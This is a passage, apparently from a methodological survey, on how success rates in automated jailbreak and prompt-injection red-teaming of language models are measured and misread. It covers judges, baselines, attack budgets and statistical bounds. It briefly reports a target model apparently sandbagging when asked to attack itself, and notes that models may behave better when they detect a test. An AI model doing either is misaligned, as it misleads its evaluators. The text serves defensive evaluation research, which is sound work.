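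Whether a blocked reply counts as a refusal depends on what the tester is attacking. If the filter is part of the product, a fully blocked reply never reaches the attacker, so the attack has failed. If the filter belongs to the test interface and the product will run without it, the block is not evidence about the product. A software default cannot determine which case applies. Microsoft's *true false scorers*, part of PyRIT's documentation, describes a refusal detector that counts a fully blocked reply as a refusal without consulting a model, but sends a partly blocked reply to the model for scoring as usual. DefectDojo, a platform for tracking security findings that can import PyRIT's results, separates undetermined outcomes, infrastructure errors and refusals. Its documentation notes that a rate limit or timeout is not evidence about the target.

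Testers can detect this kind of false floor by publishing the number of unscored and failed attempts beside the success rate. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides these counts. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict, for which Inspect reports 50% accuracy on two scored samples. The summary can still omit unscored attempts when each sample has several attempts. With the default settings, a sample with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt averages to fully correct and adds nothing to the unscored count. By the same rule, a sample with one failed attack and one unscored attack would score zero without adding to the unscored count, so testers need to look at the individual attempts.

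### Attackers that refuse or hold back

Most attackers are language models with safety training, and they may decline to write an attack. If the software counts the empty turn as an attempt, the target is scored as having resisted a message it never received. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) reports in *ADVERSA* that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. Owiredu-Ashley then trained a dedicated attacker on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and ran five conversations of up to ten rounds against each of three targets. The attacker still refused three times, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks than the others. The effect was probably small, because Gemini's conversations lasted 41 rounds in total and three of the four successes in the experiment came in the first round.

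Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, measured a much larger effect in tests on AI agents. After each failed attack, the target model explained why it had failed. Either a separate session of the same model or the target's own session then had to turn that explanation into the next attack. Overall, the separate session succeeded on 63.2% of tasks and the target's own session on 46.2%. The share of tasks with a refusal was 13.9% with the separate session and 47.8% with the target's own.

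Refusals account for only part of the loss. In one agent framework, OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 went from almost no refusals to refusing on 84.0% of tasks. In another, the OpenAI Agents SDK, it refused on only 3.6%, but it wrote worse attacks, and its success rate with direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but make no claim about the model's motives. The separate attacker also worked in a context set up for attacking, with a record of earlier attempts, and that alone could make its attacks better. The separate attacker also did better with GPT-5.5, but by only 2.4 to 10.6 percentage points over the target's own session.

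None of these success rates is near zero. But a tester who saw only the 46.2% would mistake the missing successes for resistance in the target, and where successes are rare, the missing ones could be the only ones.

Refusals by the attacker are easy to detect if the software logs every turn and reports how many attacks reached the target. Testers should also check why a turn is empty. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) corrects its own earlier draft, which had attributed a 42% refusal rate to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, after an audit traced all 91 apparent refusals to capacity failures at the provider.

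An attacker that holds back leaves no such trace in a log, so the tester has to run it on a target that a competent attacker can beat, or try a different attacker on the same target. This check is worth repeating regularly, because an attacker can change without notice. Partway through their project, Noumi and colleagues found that their attack-writing component had begun refusing work it had done the week before. They had not changed any code, but the provider had changed its safety classifier. They now recommend running a fixed set of test requests at the start of every campaign, so that nobody mistakes such a change for an improvement in the target.

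### Unrecognised and unreachable goals

An attacker can also achieve its goal and get no credit because the judge checks for something else. If the goal is to make the chatbot break a business rule, a judge that checks only for leaked data will record a failure every time, and a search guided by those scores will stay flat or drift towards data leaks. To avoid this, ACEA lets the attacker's objective be declared before the contest, along with the criteria for success and, optionally, text whose appearance decides the result without a model's judgement. It counts leaks of unrelated secrets separately. Under an earlier scoring scheme without that category, the scores of one thirty-round contest added up to 27.

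Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how many successes automated judges miss when the success rate is near the floor. They ran an older attack method on two small Llama models and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight judges. A human annotator found 48 successes, a rate of 4.6%. Of these, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, missed 3, a check for refusal phrases missed 7, the HarmBench classifier missed 21, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. Much of the difference came from what each judge checks for. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation. At most nine of the 48 successes were detected by all eight judges.

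The scoring threshold had a similar effect. When a judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 and above as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top rating gave 1.3%. All of these results depend on a single annotator's labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than the truth. For some fake news requests, it is debatable whether an absurd story counts as harm. Still, the example shows how a tester could choose a reputable judge and miss most of a small number of successes.

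To detect whether the judge is missing successful attacks, a tester can give it replies that clearly meet the attacker's goal and see whether it marks them as successes. The tester can also read a random sample of the recorded failures. If 5% of them are really successes, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

A goal may also be impossible to reach in the test environment, for example because the file the attacker needs is missing or the planted instructions sit on a page the agent never opens. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a system that screens its test cases for such faults. It checks that each case has an observable sign of success, that this sign is absent before the agent starts, and that the agent will come across the attack during its normal task. It then runs the case on a probe model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro by default. A successful attack proves that the case is winnable,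 which gives every case its own positive control. This selection favours attacks that work on the probe model, so the success rate on the selected cases is a poor measure of how well attacks work in general, but a rate of zero is easier to interpret.

### How much a true zero rules out

Suppose the tester has ruled out all these faults and the search still has no successes. If each of $n$ attempts has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

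$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If all thirty attempts fail, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 9.5%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 10%. The bound is high enough to matter in practice, because at a success rate of 9.5%, another thirty attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate not ruled out (95%) | Chance of no successes if the true rate is 1% |
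|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% |

These bounds apply only to the attacker tested, so they can be a poor guide to how well the target resists other attackers. Yin and colleagues measured two frozen attackers against GPT-5.6-Terra. One never succeeded in 1,800 attempts, which puts an upper bound of about 0.17% on its success rate if the attempts were independent. The other succeeded 1.9% of the time on the same tasks, more than ten times that bound.

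Software testers can estimate the risk of an error even when no test has exposed one. *STADS* (2018) treats testing like an ecologist's survey, in which each kind of program behaviour is a species. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, an error would be a new kind, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance of finding one next. For example, if 1,000 replies from a chatbot fall into twelve kinds of refusal and two of those kinds appeared only once, the estimate is 0.2%. Applying this to red-teaming would require a sensible way to sort replies into kinds. It would also require attacks drawn from an unchanging source, but an adaptive search keeps changing its attacks.

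### What a clean result is worth as evidence

An upper bound does not show how strongly a clean result favours a safe system over an unsafe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio, the chance of the result from an unsafe system divided by its chance from a safe one. If the unsafe system produces harmful output at a rate $p_u$ and the safe one at a rate $p_s$, the ratio for $n$ prompts without any harm is

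$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful replies to the full list 59% of the time, and a system with half that rate 77% of the time. A regulator who initially thought a system was equally likely to have either rate would, after a clean result, still give the higher rate a 44% chance. The same list distinguishes higher harm rates well. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would reduce the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

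Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds on a given budget. To shift the odds tenfold towards the system with half the harm rate, a clean test needs 458 prompts if the worse rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds less than twofold once the worse rate is below about 0.0014%. Reanalysing the same results cannot raise the ceiling, but a more sensitive judge can, because it detects harms that the old judge missed and so raises the rates being compared.

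For a red-teaming search, Kaur replaces the harm rates $p_u$ and $p_s$ with the procedure's chances of success, $q_1$ against an unsafe system and $q_0$ against a safe one. The likelihood ratio keeps the same form. If the chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed search shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed searches shift the odds less than eightfold. If both are 90%, failed searches are no evidence, however many there are. Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the formula, and they do not describe any real procedure.

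The formula also shows why a weak attacker's failures are little evidence of safety. If a search succeeds against 2% of unsafe systems and 1% of safe ones, it will usually fail against both, and it would take 227 failed searches to shift the odds tenfold.

Testers therefore need an estimate of $q_1$, which requires a positive control. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability but almost never report how often their procedures bring it out. The control should also resemble the weakness in question. In the ACEA experiment, the attacker succeeded in 21 of thirty rounds, but this was against a chatbot with almost no defence, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the attacker would find a flaw that lets through one attack in a hundred. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. If the real target does this and the control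 model doesn't, the tester will overestimate $q_1$ and put too much trust in a result of zero successes.

The other chance, $q_0$, is harder to measure because testers would need a system they already know to be acceptably safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on $q_0$, which is cautious because it understates the value of a clean result.

### Adaptive searches and independence

These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but in an adaptive search each attempt depends on the ones before it. A similar bound still holds under the hypothesis that every attempt has at least a 9.5% chance of success, whatever happened before it. Thirty failures in a row then have at most a 5% chance, even if the attacker chose each attack after reading all the earlier replies. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on a general tool for such cases, the e-value.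 This is a score whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, however the tester picks the tests and whenever the tester stops. Here the score would start at 1, be multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.095) after each failure, and drop to zero after a success. After thirty failures it reaches 20, which is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

But rejecting that hypothesis shows only that some of the attempts had a chance below 9.5%. A fresh search could still do much better. Suppose half of all searches get stuck on an approach that never succeeds, while the other half succeed in 20% of their rounds. The average success rate is 10%, but about half of all thirty-round searches would have no successes, compared with about 4% if every round independently had a 10% chance.

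The three repeats in the ACEA experiment look somewhat like this. If every round had had the same independent 13.3% chance of success, the average of the three runs, the probability of a run without any successes would have been only 1.4%, and the probability of at least one such run in three about 4%. The variance in success rates between runs was about 3.5 times what would be expected from independent rounds. Dividing the number of observations by this ratio, called the design effect, gives a rough effective sample size. Thirty rounds would then be worth about nine independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate for a run with no successes would rise from 9.5% to nearly 30%. Three runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but extra variation between runs is plausible because the attacker carried hints from one round to the next.

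Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of the problem. In Kaur's example, ten prompts are written from each template, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent ones.

Kaur is stricter about adaptive searches and counts each whole search as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Another trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. A single failed search therefore rules out almost nothing, because the 95% upper bound on the chance that a search succeeds is still 95%. Five failed searches lower the bound to 45%, and thirty, which take 900 rounds in ACEA, lower it to 9.5%.

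Treating the whole search as the unit is right if the question is whether another search would succeed, but it may waste information if the search hardly adapts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google study, found that several adaptive steps did no better than repeating the first step. Attempts in such a search are closer to independent draws. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, found that their attacker did better when it could see earlier replies. Adaptive attempts may also become more alike over time. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs in which the variety of attacks on the same behaviour fell by 37% to 39% within twelve rounds. Those figures are probably too high, because the experiment stopped when variety had fallen far enough and because the decline was smaller among attacks of equal length. The attackers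 in those runs were also succeeding more often than at the start, so the same may not happen in a search that never succeeds. Running several fresh searches and comparing their success rates is the most direct way to find out how far the attempts depend on one another.

Adaptive search might also get around Kaur's ceiling. A fixed list needs roughly $1/p$ prompts, up to a constant factor, to find a harm of rate $p$, and Kaur considers the most important open question to be whether adaptive search can do better for rare harms. When every score is zero, the search can't learn from the scores where to look, so it would have to learn from the content of the failures. There is some evidence that it can. Kang and colleagues compared two sources of explanations for failed attacks, with a separate attacker writing the next attack each time. The attacker succeeded on 57.3% of tasks when the explanations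 came from an outside critic and on 63.2% when they came from the target's own session. Removing the target's reasoning from that session lowered the success rate by 6 to 17 points. The failed attacks all had the same score, so the better explanations must have carried information that the score did not. However, the attacker beat these targets more often than not, and nobody has yet shown the same gain on a target that refuses nearly everything.

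## Targets that comply with nearly everything

A success rate close to 100% may mean that the search found strong attacks, but it can also result from a target that complies without any attack, a judge that passes worthless replies, a budget so large that almost any method would succeed, or harmless requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. They compare violating this condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for. Unequal budgets violate the first condition, while lenient judges and harmless requests violate the second.

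### Direct-request baselines

An attack deserves credit only for successes that the tester would not have had without it. To measure the baseline, the tester sends each request unmodified to the same target and scores the responses with the same judge. If these direct requests succeed at a rate $b$, even a perfect attack can add only $1-b$. In Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, the baseline ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B. An attack that scored 90% on Vicuna would have added 38 percentage points.

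Some attacks succeed less often than sending the request directly. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests directly to Vicuna 7B, 12 succeeded according to a language-model judge. Translating the requests into less common languages, with four tries per request, produced only three successes.

The baseline should also get the same number of attempts as the attack. Llama 2 7B refused all 50 of the requests that Nguyen and colleagues used when each was sent once. When each was sent 100 times at an ordinary sampling temperature, the model gave at least one successful reply to half of them according to the same judge, and to about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. None of the eight attacks exceeded 30% on this model, although they had at most 25 replies to choose from.

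Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect with Chu and colleagues' prompts. The original comparison used the best of about 50 attempts for each method but only a single direct attempt for the baseline. With 50 direct attempts at a high temperature, the baseline success rate on Llama 2 7B was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and many others below 60%. The judges were not identical, and some of the 83% may be nonsense that the judge passed, because high temperatures make replies erratic. Even so, most of these methods may have been little better than asking directly many times.

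Baselines matter for other kinds of failure too. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) tested 12 attack methods on 13 models that answer questions about physical scenes, such as what a car will do next. Most of the attacks steer the model towards one particular wrong answer. Before any attack, eight of the models chose that answer 25.5% of the time (range 21.2% to 30.9%). Lou and colleagues point out that this is close to the 25% expected by chance with four options.

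That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because 25% is the rate for blind guessing, and these eight models answered about 67% of the unaltered questions correctly. If their errors had been spread evenly over three wrong options, they would have chosen each one about 11% of the time. They chose the attacker's answer more than twice as often as that, so either it was already a common mistake or many questions had fewer than four options. In both cases, an attack that produced that answer 30% of the time would have added less than five percentage points.

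Lou and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success in their main success rate, so the baseline is the error rate without an attack, 32.9%. One attack, which alters only parts of the image, had almost no effect, scoring 33.0%. Blending a picture of the wrong answer into the image, without any optimisation, scored 44.8%.

The choice of outcome can also hide differences between attacks. On 400 cases with one model, an attack on the text prompt scored 55.0% and an attack on the image 55.2% when any error counted as a success. When only the intended wrong answer counted, the text attack raised the rate by 29.4 points over the no-attack control, and the image attack by only 15.9. Subtracting the same error rate from the first two scores would not have revealed this difference.

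### Lenient judges

Early jailbreak studies often counted a reply as a success if it lacked a stock phrase of refusal. As *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes, a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues compared this phrase check with a language model that followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring scheme that rates whether a reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. These are their results on Vicuna 7B for the six attacks that scored at least 90% on the phrase check:

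| Method | No refusal phrase | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 100% | 6% |
| Genetic search | 100% | 64% |
| Repeated rewriting | 98% | 64% |
| PAIR | 96% | 34% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient search | 90% | 34% |
| Direct request | 30% | 24% |

The six attacks' scores fall within ten points of each other under the phrase check but span 94 points under the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 100% score for persuasion also calls for caution, because the same model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the replies.

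A formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for judge error explains why the scores bunch together. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of real failures that it passes. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

For two attacks with true rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ and the same judge errors, the measured difference is therefore $(t-f)(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$. If the judge marks every real success and 90% of the failures as successful, attacks with true rates of 10% and 50% score 91% and 95%, so a true difference of 40 points shrinks to a measured difference of 4.

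If the judge's error rates differ between systems, it can also create a gap where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's errors raise the measured rate to 60% for one system and lower it to 46% for the other.

A language model judge makes fewer of these errors but does not eliminate them. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that a widely used GPT-4 judging method overestimates success by 27% on average. False successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, and those errors are independent, a target that never complies will appear to comply with 92% of requests after 50 attempts at each.

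### Raising the success threshold

When the judge gives a graded score, the tester can make success harder by raising the threshold. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) did this in an evolutionary search for templates that pack a multi-turn attack into a single prompt. GPT-4.1 was both the target and the judge, with scores from 0 to 1. In preliminary runs the threshold was 0.25, and Kim and colleagues considered the starting templates saturated. After they raised it to 0.70, the search ran for five generations and produced two new template families. The overall success rate was 44.8% (103 of 230 trials).

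The earlier setting was probably not near a ceiling. Its success rate was 65.4%, but from only 26 valid trials, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 81%. At 65.4%, the variance $p(1-p)$ is 0.226, close to the maximum of 0.25, and about 97% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. Kim and colleagues also don't report a five-generation run at the lower threshold, which they would need to show that the change made the difference.

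The longer search also did not produce better attacks. The success rate fell from about 50% in the first generation to about 38% in the fifth. The new families reached 47.5% and 37.5% on GPT-4.1, compared with 52% for the best two of the three starting templates. In a further test on five models, the better new family averaged 36.6% and the best starting template 36.0%, a negligible difference with 500 trials each. It is unclear which threshold guided the search, because the paper's appendix defines success as at least 3 on a five-point scale and gives rates of 60% to 70% per generation.

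There is some evidence that the stricter threshold not only created headroom but also made the success rate a better measure of useful help to an attacker. Of the 127 failures at 0.70, 40 (31.5%) were refusals and 87 (68.5%) were general information that nobody could act on. A judge that failed only refusals would have counted those 87 replies as successes, giving 190 out of 230 (83%) instead of 103.

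A higher score may not mean worse harm. Under the printed instructions, the judge rates how fully the reply meets the request and does not consider severity, so a detailed answer to a mildly objectionable question would outscore a vague answer to a dangerous one. Longer replies also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.34. *JailMeter* (2026) criticises StrongREJECT's scoring for a related reason, because clutter that the attack introduces into a reply can distort the score.

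Headroom alone is weak evidence that a threshold is meaningful, because setting it at the median of any list of scores, even random numbers, gives a success rate near 50% and the highest possible variance. To justify a stricter threshold, the tester could have people read replies just above and just below it, or check whether attacks selected under it do better on a held-out target. A threshold that suits one target can also be too high for another. At 0.70, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had no successful attacks in 500 trials.

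### Many attempts per request

The table applies the formula for at least one success in $k$ independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, to two pairs of methods, in each of which one method is twice as good as the other:

| Attempts | 5% per attempt | 10% per attempt | Gap (points) | 0.5% per attempt | 1% per attempt | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 |
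| 10 | 40.1% | 65.1% | 25.0 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 0.6 | 39.4% | 63.4% | 24.0 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 0.7 |

Extra attempts at first make it easier to identify the better method, but later they hide the difference. If two methods succeed on 5% and 10% of attempts, the gap between their overall success rates peaks at about 26 percentage points after 13 attempts, and by 100 attempts both rates are above 99%. For methods that succeed on 0.5% and 1% of attempts, the gap peaks after about 138 attempts. A budget that is far too large for an easy target may therefore be about right for a hard one. Testers who report the success rate at several budgets don't have to guess which one is right. They can also count the queries each method needs for its first success, which can differ even when both success rates are close to 100%.

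Comparisons between unequal budgets can mislead badly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for repeated sampling under varied settings and 31% for a gradient-based attack. The sampling method had 392 replies per request, eight from each of 49 settings, while the gradient attack had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. They suggest that a fairer test would use 392 of the 500 prompts that the gradient attack generated during its search.

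They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The success rate per reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, yet the share of prompts with at least one success rose steadily with temperature because the successes were spread over more prompts. For example, if every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, nearly all prompts will succeed at least once in 49 attempts, whereas only 20% will if that fraction of prompts always succeeds and the rest never do.

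Uneven difficulty can also produce a ceiling well below 100%, since two methods that work only on the same half of the requests will both level off at 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this unevenness by giving each request its own success probability, and predicts the success rate over many attempts from a few attempts per request.

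Changing the number of replies each attack can use can even reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a fictional-scenario attack scored 32% with one reply and a rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When they limited each to at most five replies, the fictional-scenario attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

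When attacks nearly always work, a tester can require every attempt to succeed, as *The Great Pretender* does. Methods with per-attempt success rates of 90% and 95% then score 59% and 77% over five attempts. Under the usual rule, which requires only one success, both would score above 99.9%. Against a hard target, the stricter rule pushes scores toward zero. A method with a 10% per-attempt rate scores 1% over just two attempts.

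### Agents that fail within 100 queries

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every kind of behaviour tested. This 100% failure rate is weak evidence of how safe the models were. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each model would have faced about 1,860 in each scenario, giving a 95% chance of at least one success even if each attempt had only a 0.16% chance of succeeding. The organisers instead compared the models by success rate per user session, which averaged 12.7% and differed widely between models.

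The organisers also turned 4,700 of the submitted attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. One query broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten queries broke nearly all of them for most models, and 10 to 100 were enough for almost every agent. These attacks had already worked in the competition and passed a second, stricter judge, so the figures overstate how fast a new search would succeed. The figures are also for models from early 2025. The best attacker that Yin and colleagues trained needed ten attempts per case to break 45% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra.

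*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later prompt injection competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of breaking Claude Opus 4.5 at least once and would almost certainly break Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 1,000 attempts, both chances would be above 99%, which would hide nearly all of the seventeenfold difference in success rate per attempt.

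Automated searches can reach the ceiling sooner. In customer-management tasks on *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking AI agents, an automated attacker succeeded about 37% of the time in its first round, over 85% within three rounds and nearly always within ten. Three independent rounds at 37% would have reached only 75%, so the attacker probably improved from round to round. Comparing two versions of this attacker after ten rounds would not reveal such an improvement, because both would score close to 100%.

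### Harmless and ambiguous requests

A high direct-request baseline may mean the target is unsafe, or that it is right to comply. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, including adult content, direct requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found questions about how to use dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid.

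They also reviewed the political activities category, where Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Of the ten prompts, one clearly broke the policy, two clearly did not, and seven were borderline. Attacks could therefore have a high success rate in this category even against a target that applies its policy sensibly.

Harmless requests also shrink the measured differences between attacks. If half of the requests are harmless and the target answers all of them, attacks that succeed on 20% and 60% of the harmful half score 60% and 80% overall. Reporting the baseline for each category shows which categories to check, but somebody still has to read the requests and decide what a safe target should do with each one.

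The template search by Kim and colleagues may have had this problem. Six of its twelve conversation sources were sets labelled "helpful" from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people mostly ask an assistant for ordinary help. If the program chose evenly among the sources, as the paper describes, about half the requests may have been harmless. The complete lack of successes on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be strange, because both models readily answer ordinary questions. A technical fault, such as empty replies, would be worth ruling out.

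### Testing the scoring rule with dummy targets

A tester can check a scoring rule before the search by applying it to targets whose behaviour is known. Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, did this for an evolutionary search that scores each reply from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse failures. One dummy target refused everything and the other always agreed to comply:

| Dummy target | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary requests |
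|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 4.5 | 79.9 |
| Always complies | 69.1 | 7.7 |

If the test used only adversarial prompts, the dummy that refuses everything would look like an excellent target. The ordinary requests reveal its flaw because the rule penalises refusing them. The other dummy shows how high a target can score just by agreeing. A phrase check would give it 100%, so no attack could score higher, but under this rule a reply with real harmful content can still score about 30 points more.

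The rule still gives fairly high scores to compliance without harmful content. For adversarial prompts, it gives 25 to 75 points for compliance and −20 to 30 for harm, and caps the total at 100. A full refusal scores 5, and full compliance with nothing harmful in it scores 55. The search refines any prompt that scores from 50 to 80, so against a target that always complies but never produces harmful content, it could use much of its budget refining attacks that do no harm. When a prompt scores 100, the program marks that area as saturated and searches elsewhere, which at least keeps it from trying to improve a prompt that already has the maximum score.

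Testing a rule on two dummies cannot reveal every fault in it. Pai and colleagues multiply the harm term by 1.1 if the reply reveals personal data. The harm term for a refusal is −20, so a leak changes it to −22. A target that refuses and leaks personal data therefore scores 3, which is better than the 5 for refusing without a leak. A third dummy that refused and leaked personal data would have exposed the error.

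## How saturated targets distort comparisons between methods

Even with the same budget and a reliable judge, which a valid comparison requires, the measured difference between two attack methods depends on the target. AutoRISE, a search in which a coding agent rewrites an attack program, is a useful example because Gautam and colleagues ran it against targets of very different strength and published the scores for all of them.

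### Two runs from the same starting point

The first run used four moderately resistant development targets (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3) and lasted 36 episodes, each a single edit and test. The second used two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, and lasted 150 episodes. Both runs began with the same program of nine attack techniques and used the same judges.

On the moderate targets, three of the starting techniques accounted for 90% of the successes, which accumulated steadily from the first episodes. On the frontier targets, the starting techniques stalled at a success rate of 1% to 2%, and the run made little progress until the agent found two new kinds of attack, which accounted for 97% of the run's successes. The run on moderate targets produced 579 successes, about 16 per episode, at a cost of about 7 cents each. The run on frontier targets produced 258, fewer than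 two per episode, at about 29 cents each.

A success rate of 1% to 2% gives an agent little information. At that rate, 40 attempts, about the fewest behind any score in the GPT-4.1 experiment, have a 45% to 67% chance of producing no successes. The composite score that guided the agent also rewarded variety and coverage, so it could still change between episodes when the success rate did not.

The same starting techniques look nearly sufficient after the first run and almost useless after the early part of the second. The difference also affected the final sets of prompts. Gautam and colleagues kept 200 successful prompts from each run, preferring those that had drawn the most severe replies. They could discard about two thirds of the successes from the first run but only about a fifth from the second.

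### Ties near zero

They then sent both sets of prompts, along with eight older sets, to eleven models. The table gives the success rates, with the older sets reduced to their lowest and highest scores:

| Target | Used to develop | Older sets | Moderate-target set | Frontier-target set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | moderate set | 0.3–44.0% | 91.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | neither | 0–37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
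| GPT-4.1 | moderate set | 0–39.6% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Grok 3 | moderate set | 4.6–52.4% | 86.0% | 44.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | neither | 0–41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | moderate set | 0.6–43.6% | 58.0% | 40.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | neither | 0–24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | neither | 6.2–28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | neither | 0–1.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | frontier set | 0–1.4% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
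| o4-mini | frontier set | 0–11.0% | 3.0% | 26.8% |

The best and worst older sets differ by nearly 40 percentage points on GPT-4.1. On GPT-5.2, all eight older sets fall within 1.4 points of each other, and five score exactly zero. One of those five came from AutoDAN-Turbo-R, an earlier search that builds up a library of attack strategies. That set scored 35.0% on GPT-4.1 while AdvBench's plain requests scored zero, but both score zero on GPT-5.2.

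A score of zero is also imprecise. All the AutoDAN-Turbo-R scores are whole percentages, which suggests a set of 100 prompts, and 100 failures out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%. The scores on GPT-5.2 therefore can't show whether that set is better or worse than the older set that scored 1.4%.

Gautam and colleagues sent the older prompts without adapting them to GPT-5.2, so the zeros apply to those fixed prompts and may not apply to the methods that produced them. AutoDAN-Turbo-R might well have scored above zero if someone had run its search directly against GPT-5.2. The agent had not adapted the frontier-target set to GPT-5.2 either, but had developed it partly on the closely related GPT-5.4.

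Researchers who study ordinary capability tests have tried to put a number on this kind of tie. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separated the top models. They reserve the word for ties near the highest score that any model has reached, and call ties in general stagnation, because better models may later pull apart on the same test. Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with its standard error:

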